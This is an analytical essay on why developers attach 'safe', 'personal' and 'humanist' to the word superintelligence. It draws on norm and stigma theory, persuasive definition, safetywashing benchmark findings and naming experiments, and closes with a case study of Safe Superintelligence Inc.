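# "Safe," "personal" and "humanist" superintelligence: qualifying labels as a defense against stigma

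## The goal of superintelligence and the names given to it, 2024–2026

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Between June 2024 and November 2025, three developers announced that they were building it, each putting an adjective before the word. Safe Superintelligence Inc., a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, wants to build "safe superintelligence". Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, promises "personal superintelligence". Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models, is working toward "humanist superintelligence". These names are qualifying labels, which add a word to a contested noun to specify one version of what it describes. "Superintelligence" without such a word is the bare noun.

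In October 2025, between Meta's announcement and Microsoft's, scientists and public figures signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The timing raises the suspicion that the companies expected a prohibition and wanted their own version to remain permitted. That suspicion is hard to judge without knowing what the developers and their critics meant by "superintelligence", and who announced what when.

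### Superintelligence and AGI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its usual meaning in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels in only one domain. Bostrom did allow narrower uses, such as an "engineering superintelligence", if the writer states the restriction.

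Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across most or all cognitive tasks, is a lower bar than superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, made a similar distinction in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He wrote that people often take AGI as the point where AI matches humans at all tasks, and that superintelligence begins when it goes far beyond them. He added that a superintelligent system would have an open-ended ability to learn how to learn, and so would probably keep improving. AGI is then a stage on the way to superintelligence rather than an alternative goal. Hetzner (2024) explained the two terms to *Fortune* readers in the same way in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, writing that experts expect machines to keep developing after they reach the human level.

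Beyond this, definitions vary. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, organized the call for a prohibition. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) defined superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". (The institute's website dates the release March 2026, although the campaign began the previous October.) This definition is less demanding than Bostrom's in both respects, since it requires only "most" tasks and any margin over the best human. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, described more capable systems, potentially "wiser than all of humanity combined". A system that narrowly beat the best human experts at most tasks would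 meet Hardin's definition but fall well short of Goldman and Kahn's description.

Developers use the term even more loosely. Safe Superintelligence announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" in its founding statement but did not define superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not define it either in his July 2025 letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. A year later, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote of "superintelligence beyond human capacity" but also imagined a superintelligent lawyer and a "cybersecurity superintelligence", each superhuman in only one field. Suleyman defined superintelligence broadly, then predicted "medical superintelligence" within a few years, citing as early evidence a system that diagnoses difficult cases from a medical journal. Bostrom would accept that phrase because it includes the restriction to medicine.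 But readers who see "superintelligence" in a company announcement cannot assume that it means a machine better than people at nearly everything.

AGI is also a contractual term. Under the partnership that OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud would remain the exclusive host of OpenAI's API, until AGI arrived. According to OpenAI (2025), an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and the two companies would share revenue until it did. None of the terms OpenAI published at the time depended on superintelligence, so the two words were not interchangeable, at least for Microsoft.

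### Norms, stigma and taboo

A norm is a shared expectation about what actors of a given kind may and may not do, backed by disapproval of those who break it. Norms and laws can exist without each other. Stigma is disapproval of an actor for what it is or does, which lowers its standing. It can affect a company's dealings that have little to do with the original offence, such as hiring or finding partners. A taboo is the strongest kind of norm. People who hold one refuse to consider the forbidden act at all, whatever its benefits. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald used the word for the attitude that, she argues, helped keep governments from using nuclear weapons after 1945.

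*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, gives the standard account of how norms grow. In the first stage, emergence, committed advocates called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade a critical mass of governments. If they succeed, other governments quickly adopt the norm in a cascade, often for the sake of their reputation and without being persuaded. In the last stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Many candidate norms never get past emergence.

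Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about states, so applying their scheme to companies extends it. Still, the campaign against superintelligence seems to have reached only the emergence stage. Three firms publicly announced the goal under their own names, so it is plainly not taboo. There is some disapproval, however. Hardin reports a US poll in which 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. But the institute released that poll together with its call for a prohibition, and objecting to superintelligence in a poll is much easier than shunning a company for pursuing it.

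The stage a norm has reached matters for the labels. While a norm is emerging, people are still arguing over exactly what it forbids, and interested parties can hope to influence the answer. By the time people have internalized it, the exceptions are mostly settled. A company that wanted the norm to allow some form of superintelligence would do best to describe that form early.

### Timeline

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.
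- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign it.
- 19 June 2024: Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy announce Safe Superintelligence Inc.
- 30 July 2025: Zuckerberg publishes his letter on personal superintelligence.
- 22 October 2025: The Future of Life Institute launches the Statement on Superintelligence, which asks for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.
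- 28 October 2025: OpenAI and Microsoft announce a revised agreement that lets Microsoft pursue AGI independently.
- 6 November 2025: Suleyman publishes his essay on humanist superintelligence and announces a team to build it.
- 10 August 2026: Zuckerberg publishes his second essay, on distributing superintelligence to everyone.
- 14 September 2026: Microsoft AI publishes a draft code of conduct for its future models.

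The Statement on Superintelligence cannot have prompted the labels "safe" and "personal", since "safe" came sixteen months before it and "personal" came twelve weeks before it. If Sutskever and Zuckerberg were responding to the prospect of a norm, they had to infer it from the two letters of 2023 or from the general mood. The letter on extinction risk is the harder of the two to see as a source of stigma, because industry leaders signed it themselves.

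Only "humanist" came after the Statement, by fifteen days. Goldman and Kahn reported that, until the agreement was revised, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred it from doing its own AGI research and had capped the size of the models it could train. Suleyman published his essay nine days after the companies announced that Microsoft was free to proceed. The timing is equally consistent with a reaction to the campaign and with a company announcing a project as soon as its contract allowed.

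Microsoft's code of September 2026 is a draft, as Revell (2026) made clear in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, though it is easy to mistake for settled policy. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, introduced it as a code that will steer the company toward a humanist approach, but Microsoft does not yet train its models on it. According to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*, the company opened a six-week public consultation, ending in late October, and plans to revise the text before using it from 2027. The announcement came two days after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a plan to slow AI development. Microsoft could hardly have written a document of nearly forty pages in those two days, but it may well have timed the release in response. Microsoft AI titled its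 announcement *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), keeping the adjective and leaving out "superintelligence".

### Whether the developers "renamed" their work

Journalists have described these announcements as rebranding, which is only loosely accurate. Goldman and Kahn called Microsoft the latest company to "rebrand" its advanced AI work as a drive toward superintelligence. They also applied the word to Meta, which had gathered its AI efforts into Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025.

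This explanation does not fit Safe Superintelligence, which had no earlier name to replace. "I am starting a new company," Sutskever wrote in the post that Hetzner reproduced. At OpenAI he had jointly led a team that worked on keeping a future superintelligence under control, so "safe superintelligence" reads most naturally as a short description of the work he had already been doing.

Meta changed the noun it used for its goal. In January 2024, Zuckerberg described the company's long-term aim as building general intelligence. About a year and a half later, Meta used "superintelligence" in the name of its new laboratory, and within weeks Zuckerberg's public letter added "personal." Microsoft's case is similar. Its contract with OpenAI used the term AGI, and since March 2024 Suleyman had been running a consumer AI unit, which for about a year before his essay had also been trying to make Microsoft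 less dependent on OpenAI. His essay introduced the new team, "superintelligence" as its general goal, and the label "humanist" on the same day.

Meta and Microsoft each adopted the noun "superintelligence" and its qualifying adjective almost together, so we can't compare either company's language before and after the adjective. If a company had spent years building "superintelligence" under that name alone, drawn criticism for it and then adopted a softer phrase, such a comparison would be possible, and the adjective would be fairly good evidence of stigma.

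The sequence is also hard to explain if the companies were trying to avoid disapproval, because they moved toward the more alarming word. A firm worried about its reputation could have kept talking about AGI, or about assistants and medical tools, and let others claim superintelligence. The companies may have wanted the word for other reasons. Goldman and Kahn thought that superintelligence was, for the time being, "better marketing than science", and a grand goal may help attract researchers and investors. On that view, the adjective reduces the disapproval attached to a noun the company wanted anyway. This is plausible, but it means that fear of disapproval was not the only motive.

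### The anticipation reading

The anticipation reading is the claim that developers chose these labels because they expected a norm against superintelligence and wanted to shape its exceptions. There is some support for this in what they wrote. In the essay that introduced "humanist superintelligence", Suleyman invited a discussion of "what societal boundaries, norms and laws we want around this process" and said Microsoft AI would welcome that discussion. He had therefore at least thought about a norm, but this doesn't establish that he chose the label for that reason. Nor is it evidence about Sutskever or Zuckerberg, who may have had different reasons from his and from each other's.

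All three labels have other possible explanations. Companies choose names to stand apart from competitors, and Goldman and Kahn took "humanist" to be a deliberate contrast with OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft's contract explains much of the timing of its statement. The founders may also believe that their version is the right one to build. Lawmakers might later find a label's wording convenient and use it to create an exception nobody had planned, but that would not show why the developer chose the label. The anticipation reading is a claim about motive, so it depends on whether the three developers would have picked the same words had they expected no norm against superintelligence.

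## What a qualifying word does to a contested name

A developer who expected a norm against superintelligence would want an adjective that could keep its product acceptable under that norm, and not every adjective could. Some adjectives pick out a subset of the things a noun covers. Others indicate that the thing falls outside the noun's meaning, or praise it without changing what the noun covers. Whether a ban on superintelligence would cover a "safe", "personal" or "humanist" version depends on which of these the adjective does.

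### Kinds of adjective

"Red" in "red car" picks out a subset of cars, so a park that bans cars also bans red ones. Most adjectives that pick out a subset do so by a standard that depends on the noun. A skillful surgeon is a surgeon who is good at surgery, but she may play the violin badly.

"Fake" negates the noun it qualifies, since a fake gun is not a gun. Ordinary usage is slightly inconsistent, because people also ask whether a gun is real or fake, as though both were guns. Whether a ban on guns covers replicas therefore depends on how its drafters define "gun".

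An adjective can also describe a noun without narrowing its meaning. "Deadly" in "the deadly cobra" doesn't help anyone decide which cobra to avoid, because all cobras are deadly, but in "the deadly mushroom" the word is essential because only some mushrooms are. Whether an adjective restricts a noun or only describes it therefore depends partly on what the speaker believes about the thing named.

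"Safe" most naturally picks out a subset of superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence would cover the safe kind unless the drafters wrote an exception. However, the word doesn't set a standard for safety. A safe toy is unlikely to hurt a child and a safe investment is unlikely to lose money, but "safe" doesn't specify how unlikely. The word also excludes nothing if a developer calls whatever it builds safe, or believes that any sufficiently intelligent machine would be safe.

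"Personal" describes whom a thing serves or belongs to, as in "personal computer", not how powerful or dangerous it is. A personal superintelligence could be a true superintelligence that works for one user, in which case the adjective marks a subset. But a product sold under that name could also be an assistant that knows its owner very well and is no better than a human expert at most tasks. "Personal" would then work rather like "fake", since the product would not be a superintelligence, and a ban on superintelligence would not cover it.

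"Humanist" usually describes people, scholarship or a philosophy. When applied to a machine, it seems to describe what the makers want it for. One of two identical systems could then be humanist and the other not, because their makers had different purposes. An inspector could not enforce that distinction without a list of features to check.

### Persuasive definition

The philosopher Charles L. Stevenson's article *Persuasive Definitions* (1938) describes how people redirect approval by redefining words. Stevenson separated a word's descriptive meaning, which settles what it applies to, from its emotive meaning, the approval or disapproval it carries. A persuasive definition changes the descriptive meaning but keeps the emotive meaning roughly the same, which directs people's approval to something new. Stevenson imagined a community that admired "culture", by which it meant wide reading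 and acquaintance with the arts. A speaker who then announces that real culture is imaginative sensitivity moves people's admiration for the well-read to a trait he values more. Stevenson noticed that such definitions often use the words "real" and "true".

Almost everyone approves of safety before asking what it consists of. Suppose a developer defined a "safe" system as one that refuses to help with weapons. Listeners who thought "safe" meant that humans could always control the system might approve of it for that reason, even though the developer's definition is much narrower.

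"Superintelligence" inspires both awe and alarm. A developer who adds "humanist" tries to make people feel better about the machine without changing the description of its abilities. Stevenson called this a quasi-definition in *Ethics and Language* (1944).

None of this has to be dishonest, and Stevenson thought people often do it without noticing. Critics of AI can do it too. For example, Hardin's definition of superintelligence extends an alarming word to systems that Bostrom's definition would exclude.

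### The contrast effect

A fishmonger who advertises "mercury-free tuna" makes his customers wonder about the tuna next door, even though he hasn't mentioned it. Listeners assume that a speaker who adds a word had a reason to add it, a habit the philosopher Paul Grice analyzed in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). In the same way, "safe superintelligence" suggests that other superintelligence would be unsafe. The suggestion is not part of the phrase's meaning, and a speaker can withdraw it by adding that all superintelligence will be safe, though few would bother.

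Anyone who promises "safe" superintelligence concedes part of the critics' case, because they can hardly go on to call fear of the ordinary kind baseless. A developer who thought superintelligence was harmless, and expected the public to agree, would do better to say "superintelligence" without a qualifier.

The qualifying word also helps a company commercially, because it casts suspicion on competitors without naming them. We therefore cannot infer from the contrast effect whether the company was preparing for a norm or competing for customers and staff, since the same word serves both purposes. "Safe" has the clearest opposite of the three labels and should produce the strongest effect. The opposite of "personal" is something like "shared" or "centralized", which most people do not find frightening in itself.

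### Answers to disapproval

A company facing disapproval of superintelligence has roughly four options. It could deny the charge by arguing that superintelligence is harmless or that it isn't building any. It could stop using the word. It could keep the word and add a qualifier such as "safe" or "personal." Or it could accept the charge with pride and present itself as the firm brave enough to do what timid people condemn.

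Political scientists have studied similar choices among states. Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, adapted the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on stigmatized people and distinguished three strategies. In stigma recognition, a state accepts the judgment against it and tries to become normal, as in her account Germany did by gradually acknowledging the Nazi past and seeking acceptance from the countries that had shunned it. In stigma rejection, a state agrees that the deviant category exists but denies belonging to it, as Austria did. In counter-stigmatization, a state takes pride in the stigma, as Cuba did.

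Adding a qualifier to "superintelligence" comes closest to stigma rejection. The developer agrees that a reckless superintelligence would deserve the disapproval, but denies that its own is reckless. Under stigma recognition, the developer would apologize and probably stop. Dropping the word "superintelligence" doesn't clearly fit any of the three strategies, but *Stigmatisation in international relations*, a study of Russia and the West, adds a fourth, stigma evasion, which a change of name would seem to fit.

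According to Adler-Nissen, how a state responds to stigma depends on its resources and on whether it shares the norm behind the stigma. Weak states may have few options, while very powerful ones tend toward rejection or defiance. That would fit Meta and Microsoft, which are rich enough to ignore much criticism. It explains less about Safe Superintelligence, which was a new start-up when it chose the same kind of label.

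Companies can also respond to stigma with defiance. The start-up Lora DiCarlo won an innovation award from the technology trade show CES for a sex-tech product, but the organizers withdrew the award, calling the product "immoral, obscene, and profane". *Turning the tables on the stigmatizers in the digital age*, from the Journal of Management Studies, recounts how the company fought back and angry people online accused the organizers of sexism and double standards. CES returned the award and changed its rules for the whole category. *Counter-Stigmatization in the Digital Age* (2026), the research article on the case, treats it as a model of how the stigmatized can turn stigma on their accusers. The start-up was unusually well placed to do this because it had a specific award to win back and a double standard to point to. A developer of superintelligence would have to persuade the public that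 the people worried about extinction were in the wrong.

In *Rhetorical adaptation and resistance to international norms*, the political scientist Dixon studies what states say when they neither comply with a norm nor openly reject it. She uses the term "rhetorical adaptation" for cases where a state draws on the norm's own content to resist pressure or to make its conduct look less like a violation. She names four types: norm disregard, norm avoidance, norm interpretation and norm signaling. A label such as "safe superintelligence" looks most like norm interpretation, because its user accepts that there should be limits on superintelligence but interprets those limits in a way that leaves room for its own project.

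### Rhetorical entrapment

A company that publicly adopts a standard also gives its critics something to quote. *The Community Trap* (Schimmelfennig, 2001) uses the European Union's decision to expand into Central and Eastern Europe to show how much this can matter. Self-interest alone does not easily explain the decision. When the Community had twelve members, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early and firm commitment to enlargement. The applicants could not force the members to agree, since trade with the EU made up roughly 40–65% of most applicants' total trade but, on average, no more than about 5% of the members' external trade. The members at first offered only association, a looser tie than membership, but in March 1998 the EU opened the accession process with ten countries and began concrete negotiations with five.

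Schimmelfennig explains the change by rhetorical action, the strategic use of norm-based arguments. The Community had described itself from the start as a project for all of Europe's liberal democracies. The applicants and their allies cited this and pointed out that the members' current policy contradicted it. Reluctant governments could not openly oppose enlargement without losing credibility as members of such a community, so they stopped objecting, though they had not necessarily changed their minds. This is rhetorical entrapment, in which even a government that had endorsed the ideal purely for advantage had to behave as if it had meant it.

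Actors can escape a standard by playing it down, reinterpreting it, arguing that it does not apply to the case at hand, or citing another value that favors them. A clear standard makes all of these harder, but a developer who promises "safe" superintelligence and never defines "safe" can still use any of them. Entrapment also requires an audience whose good opinion the actor needs. European governments were such an audience for one another because they had to go on dealing with each other for decades. The closest equivalents for an AI company are its researchers, its customers and the legislators who may regulate it, and these groups do not all want the same thing.

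The evidence for the mechanism is indirect. Schimmelfennig acknowledges that he cannot show directly how the arguments affected anyone's thinking, and that the main sign of success is often opponents' silence. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2024) re-examined how far his account still applies, and Schimmelfennig replied. The Loop's *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse* argues that the trap deepens commitment among those already inclined to support enlargement but does not convert sceptics. If the same holds for companies, a label would most constrain the developers who already half believed in it.

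Both theories leave motive aside. Adler-Nissen writes that she is not trying to get inside people's heads, and Schimmelfennig says his analysis is the same whether or not actors mean what they say. Critics could therefore hold Microsoft to the word "humanist" regardless of why Suleyman chose it, and their success would not reveal his reasons.

### When a defense is pre-emptive

Most defenses respond to an accusation. Dixon's case study is how Turkey has described the Armenian genocide since the Second World War, in response to charges about events decades in the past. A pre-emptive defense comes earlier, while people are still deciding what the norm will forbid.

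China's part in the responsibility to protect is a better model for this. Under this doctrine, governments must protect their populations from mass atrocities, and other states may act if a government fails to do so. *Rhetorical adaptation, normative resistance and international order-making* (Fung, 2020) traces China's involvement from the doctrine's inception to the 2011 intervention in Libya. China worked older norms of state sovereignty into the doctrine instead of rejecting it. This changed the content of the norm and made it harder to accuse China of obstruction.

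By analogy, a label is a pre-emptive defense if its user introduces it before the norm has settled, to answer a charge critics have not yet made, and aims to influence what the norm will permit. Outsiders can check the dates and the wording but not the aim, because a founder who only wanted to build a safe machine could have published the same announcement on the same day. Better evidence of the aim would be a company asking lawmakers for an exemption that uses the wording of its label, or internal documents that discuss such an exemption.

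Even a successful pre-emptive defense needs other people's agreement. *A rhetorical approach to norm change* uses the debates over American "enhanced interrogation" during the War on Terror to argue that actors promote the reading of a norm that suits them but cannot impose it alone.

### Euphemism and safetywashing

"Enhanced interrogation" has the same grammar as "safe superintelligence", but it is a euphemism: it leaves out the contested word, "torture", and works best when listeners do not think of it. A developer who says "safe superintelligence" wants listeners to think of the contested word, because "superintelligence" conveys an ambition that "advanced assistance" would not.

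Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word "safetywashing" for a different maneuver, presenting work as safety research when it does no more for a system's safety than for its other properties. They were worried about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. If a "safety" score rises whenever a model gets more capable, a developer can train a bigger model and announce progress on safety.

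To measure the problem, the study took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and commonsense reasoning, and combined them into a single capability score for each model. The tests were weighted so that this score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. The study then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks.

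Scores on two common tests of alignment, which here means how well a model's answers match what people want, correlated strongly with general ability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on which a language model grades the replies, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. The tests of general ability had a mean correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything under 40% as low. So these alignment tests measured something very close to general ability. The figures do not show that any developer intended to mislead, and a safety test with a low correlation is not necessarily a good one.

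A developer commits safetywashing when it misdescribes work it has already done, and others can check that description against the results. "Safe superintelligence" is so far a promise about a machine nobody has built. It could become safetywashing later if a developer cited rising scores on tests like MT-Bench as proof that it was keeping the promise. By that measure, more capable systems would generally count as safer, so "safe" would not single out a kind of superintelligence, just as "deadly" in "the deadly cobra" does not single out a kind of cobra.

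### Experiments on names

In experiments, the name of a technology has changed what people think of it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two online studies with participants mostly from the United Kingdom. In the first, 397 participants each saw one of ten terms for an automated decision-making system, such as "artificial intelligence", "computer program" or "sophisticated statistical model", and rated what it referred to. The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 36% in how tangible, 18% in how capable, 14% in how controllable and 11% in how complex.

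The term made no significant difference when the same participants compared the system with a human on thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The researchers suspect that explicitly comparing the system with a person led participants to treat every term as simply "not a human". It is also possible that a name affects people's general impression of a machine more than their estimate of what it can do.

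The second study used the terms in short stories. Each of 622 participants read a story in which a manager or an automated system made a decision about an employee called Chris, then rated the decision's fairness and their trust in it on seven-point scales. The system either assigned Chris a maintenance job or judged his performance from recordings of his calls.

| Who or what made the decision | Trust, judging performance | Trust, assigning work |
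|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

When the task was judging performance, trust in "artificial intelligence" and in a "sophisticated statistical model" differed by 1.19 points, or about one standard deviation. That is a large effect for a change of name, but it is also the widest gap between any two of the six terms. Fairness ratings for the same pair were 3.00 and 4.05. A longer questionnaire about procedural justice showed no effect of the term. The task mattered more than the name, since trust in "artificial intelligence" was almost two and a half points higher when it only assigned work than when it judged performance.

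Participants trusted the "sophisticated statistical model" more than any other automated system to judge performance but less than any other to assign work, so a flattering name doesn't seem to help everywhere. Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that names matter more where people are already uneasy about using a machine, because they look harder for clues about it. If so, a label could have a large effect on how people view superintelligence. The researchers also expect the effect to shrink when people have concrete information about the system, which would make a label most useful to a developer early on, before there is anything to inspect.

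The studies don't show what effect "safe", "personal" or "humanist" has, because they compared whole terms. No group saw "statistical model" without the favorable adjective "sophisticated", so we can't tell how much the adjective contributed. The studies also measured opinions rather than behavior, and their data come from the COVID-19 pandemic, before ChatGPT made AI an everyday product for many people. A direct test would randomly assign people to read about "superintelligence" or "safe superintelligence", keep everything else the same, and ask whether they would support a ban.

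### Three questions for any label

To judge how much a qualifying label commits its user to, it helps to ask what the label excludes, who decides whether a system qualifies, and whether the user's own project could fail the test. "Clean coal", a phrase that American industry and government have used since the 1980s, shows that a label can be strict on one of these points and loose on another.

The term "clean coal" has come to exclude more plants over time. The US Department of Energy's clean coal program of the 1980s dealt mainly with sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, the pollutants that cause acid rain. In that sense the term excluded plants without modern pollution controls. As concern about the climate grew, people increasingly used it for plants that capture their carbon dioxide, which would exclude almost every coal plant in operation. This is close to a persuasive definition, since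 "clean" kept its appeal while its meaning changed. A company with good sulfur controls could benefit from the newer, stricter sense while meeting only the older one.

Nobody certified "clean coal" as advertisers used the phrase, but Congress did write a test for the related term "refined coal" when it created a tax credit for it. Under the later version of the rules, the fuel had to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by at least 20%, and emissions of either sulfur dioxide or mercury by at least 40%. A producer could fail this test, but it didn't cover carbon dioxide, so coal could pass and do nothing for the climate.

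The more specific the owner's promise, the easier it is to tell whether the project has failed. In 2008 an industry group, the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, was advertising clean coal although no commercial coal power plant in the United States captured and stored most of its carbon dioxide. The group could do so because its campaign didn't tie "clean coal" to any particular plant or figure. Mississippi Power took a greater risk by committing to a specific goal. It built a plant in Kemper County to turn coal into gas and capture about 65% of the carbon dioxide. The cost rose to about $7.5 billion, and in 2017 the company gave up on coal gasification and ran the plant on natural gas, clearly missing its goal.

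The third question is what result would lead the developer to admit that its system was not safe, personal or humanist. It has to be hypothetical because nobody can inspect a superintelligence yet.

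## "Safe" superintelligence: Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Sutskever, Gross and Levy launched Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with a mission statement of 223 words, by the count in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. They called the company the world's first "straight-shot" laboratory for safe superintelligence, meaning that it would work directly toward that goal and sell nothing before reaching it, so that product cycles would not distract the staff.

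The founders attached a condition to the word "safe". They said Safe Superintelligence would treat safety and capabilities as technical problems to solve together, and would advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". Telling whether safety is ahead would require measuring both, and the founders named no measure for either. Existing benchmarks would be a poor guide, since Ren and colleagues found that two popular alignment tests largely track general ability.

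The founders thought they could have both speed and safety because their business model would insulate safety from "short-term commercial pressures", letting them "scale in peace". A company that sells products has to release them on a schedule, which tempts it to cut safety work short. The business model addresses pressure from customers and quarterly results, but not the pressure to reach superintelligence before someone else does, which may be stronger at a company with nothing else to sell.

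### Nuclear safety and content moderation

In a launch interview with Bloomberg, Sutskever said he meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to "trust and safety". GZERO Media pointed out that "trust and safety" is the usual name for content moderation teams at internet companies.

Sutskever seems to have approached AI safety the way reactor designers approach accidents. A rare accident may be impossible to undo, so they have to settle most safety questions before anyone switches the reactor on. Moderators, by contrast, deal with many small harms, and a few a day may be tolerable because a chatbot's maker can apologize for an insult and block similar replies. According to AIwire (2024), Sutskever hoped to engineer safety into the system itself instead of adding guardrails afterwards, though this was more an ambition than a known method. The press report reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Co-Founder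 Ilya Sutskever Launches Venture For Safe Superintelligence* noted that deep engineering on AI safety had been in short supply.

The nuclear sense of "safe" is stricter about catastrophe than the everyday sense, but looser about nearly everything else. A superintelligence that put millions of people out of work or filled the internet with propaganda could still be safe in the way a reactor is. Sutskever did not promise a well-behaved chatbot, though some people like the name because they picture one.

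Nuclear safety also depends on institutions that Sutskever left out of his comparison. In the United States, operating a commercial reactor requires a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has long used a benchmark of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Critics could use his analogy to ask for a published numerical safety benchmark and somebody outside the company to check it.

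### Superalignment

The nuclear comparison predates the company. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team was to work out how to align systems much more intelligent than their makers with what people want. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, it aimed to solve the technical problem of controlling such systems within four years.

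That same month, an interviewer asked Sutskever about safety. *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)* gives a transcript with comments. Sutskever compared controlling a superintelligence to keeping a nuclear reactor from melting down. The commentator thought he otherwise emphasized people and AI working together more than OpenAI's Superalignment documents did.

According to JNS, Sutskever had earlier said at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party that the goal was "to make a mankind-loving AGI", a remark that had little to do with control. So before he founded Safe Superintelligence Inc., he already had two ideas of a good machine, one that people can control and one that loves them. Both ideas recur in his later statements.

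His departure from OpenAI is weaker evidence about the label than it might seem. He was one of the board members who tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He later apologized and left the following May. JNS, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's shift toward products after ChatGPT had left his team with fewer resources to study the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team after he and Leike left.

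Leike publicly blamed OpenAI's approach to safety, saying that he had "gradually lost trust" in its leaders, Fortune (2025) reported. Sutskever said only that he had identified "a mountain that's a bit different" from his previous work. He would have had reason to start a company to pursue a new technical idea even if OpenAI had been as careful as he wished.

### What would count as failure

"Safe" does badly on all three questions about what a label excludes, who decides, and whether the project could fail. It excludes unsafe systems, but the founders named no test for identifying them, and the company itself decides what counts as safe. Without a public criterion, outsiders could not tell that the project had failed unless something went visibly and perhaps disastrously wrong.

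The company does not appear to have filled this gap since. In late August 2026, *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that the company had published no research results in two years and that its website had long held little more than the mission statement and a link for job applicants. A month earlier, the company had announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia. The joint release, NVIDIA (2026), describes the research aim as "robustly aligned" AI but mentions no safety standard, evaluation or framework.

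Safe Superintelligence may well have a demanding internal safety standard that it doesn't share, since it keeps most things secret. JNS reports that the company discourages employees from naming it on LinkedIn and requires job candidates to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks their signals, before entering the offices. Secrecy protects a technical lead, and it could even be a safety measure if the ideas would be dangerous in careless hands, but it also prevents outsiders from checking that safety is ahead of capabilities.

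Nvidia is a partial exception because it invested after getting "rare access" to the research, according to the release. But it had chips to supply, and its chief executive's published comment was about breakthroughs and computing power.

### Changes of plan since 2025

Gross left for Meta in July 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, the same month Zuckerberg published his letter on personal superintelligence. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, the podcaster Patel suggested to Sutskever that a co-founder would be unlikely to leave a company that was making breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that Meta had tried to buy the company while it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. He said that he had refused, that Gross "in some sense said yes", and that nobody else had gone to Meta.

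This account comes from one side. If it is accurate, the refusal is one of the few costly decisions that fit the founding statement, since a division of Meta could hardly have stayed insulated from commercial pressure. But a founder who just wanted to stay in charge would also have refused.

In the same interview, Sutskever sounded less sure of the straight shot, answering "Maybe" when asked whether it was still the plan. He said that superintelligence might take a long time (he guessed five to 20 years) and that he had come to think it valuable for people to see powerful AI at work. He argued that most people, including most who build AI, cannot imagine a much more powerful system from a description. He predicted that once AI felt powerful, developers would become much more "paranoid" about safety, and governments and the public would want to do something. He added that even a straight shot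 would end in a gradual release.

Patel also argued for releasing early because airplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mainly through people using them, noticing failures and correcting them. He saw no reason why superintelligence should be different. The reason, as in the nuclear comparison, would be that this method works only if the early failures are small enough to survive. Gradual release provides some of the benefit if the first versions are weak enough for their mistakes to be recoverable, but somebody still has to judge when they are.

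Sutskever also described a safe system in more detail than before. He said companies should aspire to build AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thought this might be easier than building AI that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. People seem to understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, which may be why they feel some empathy for animals. An AI might extend its concern to other beings in a similar way.

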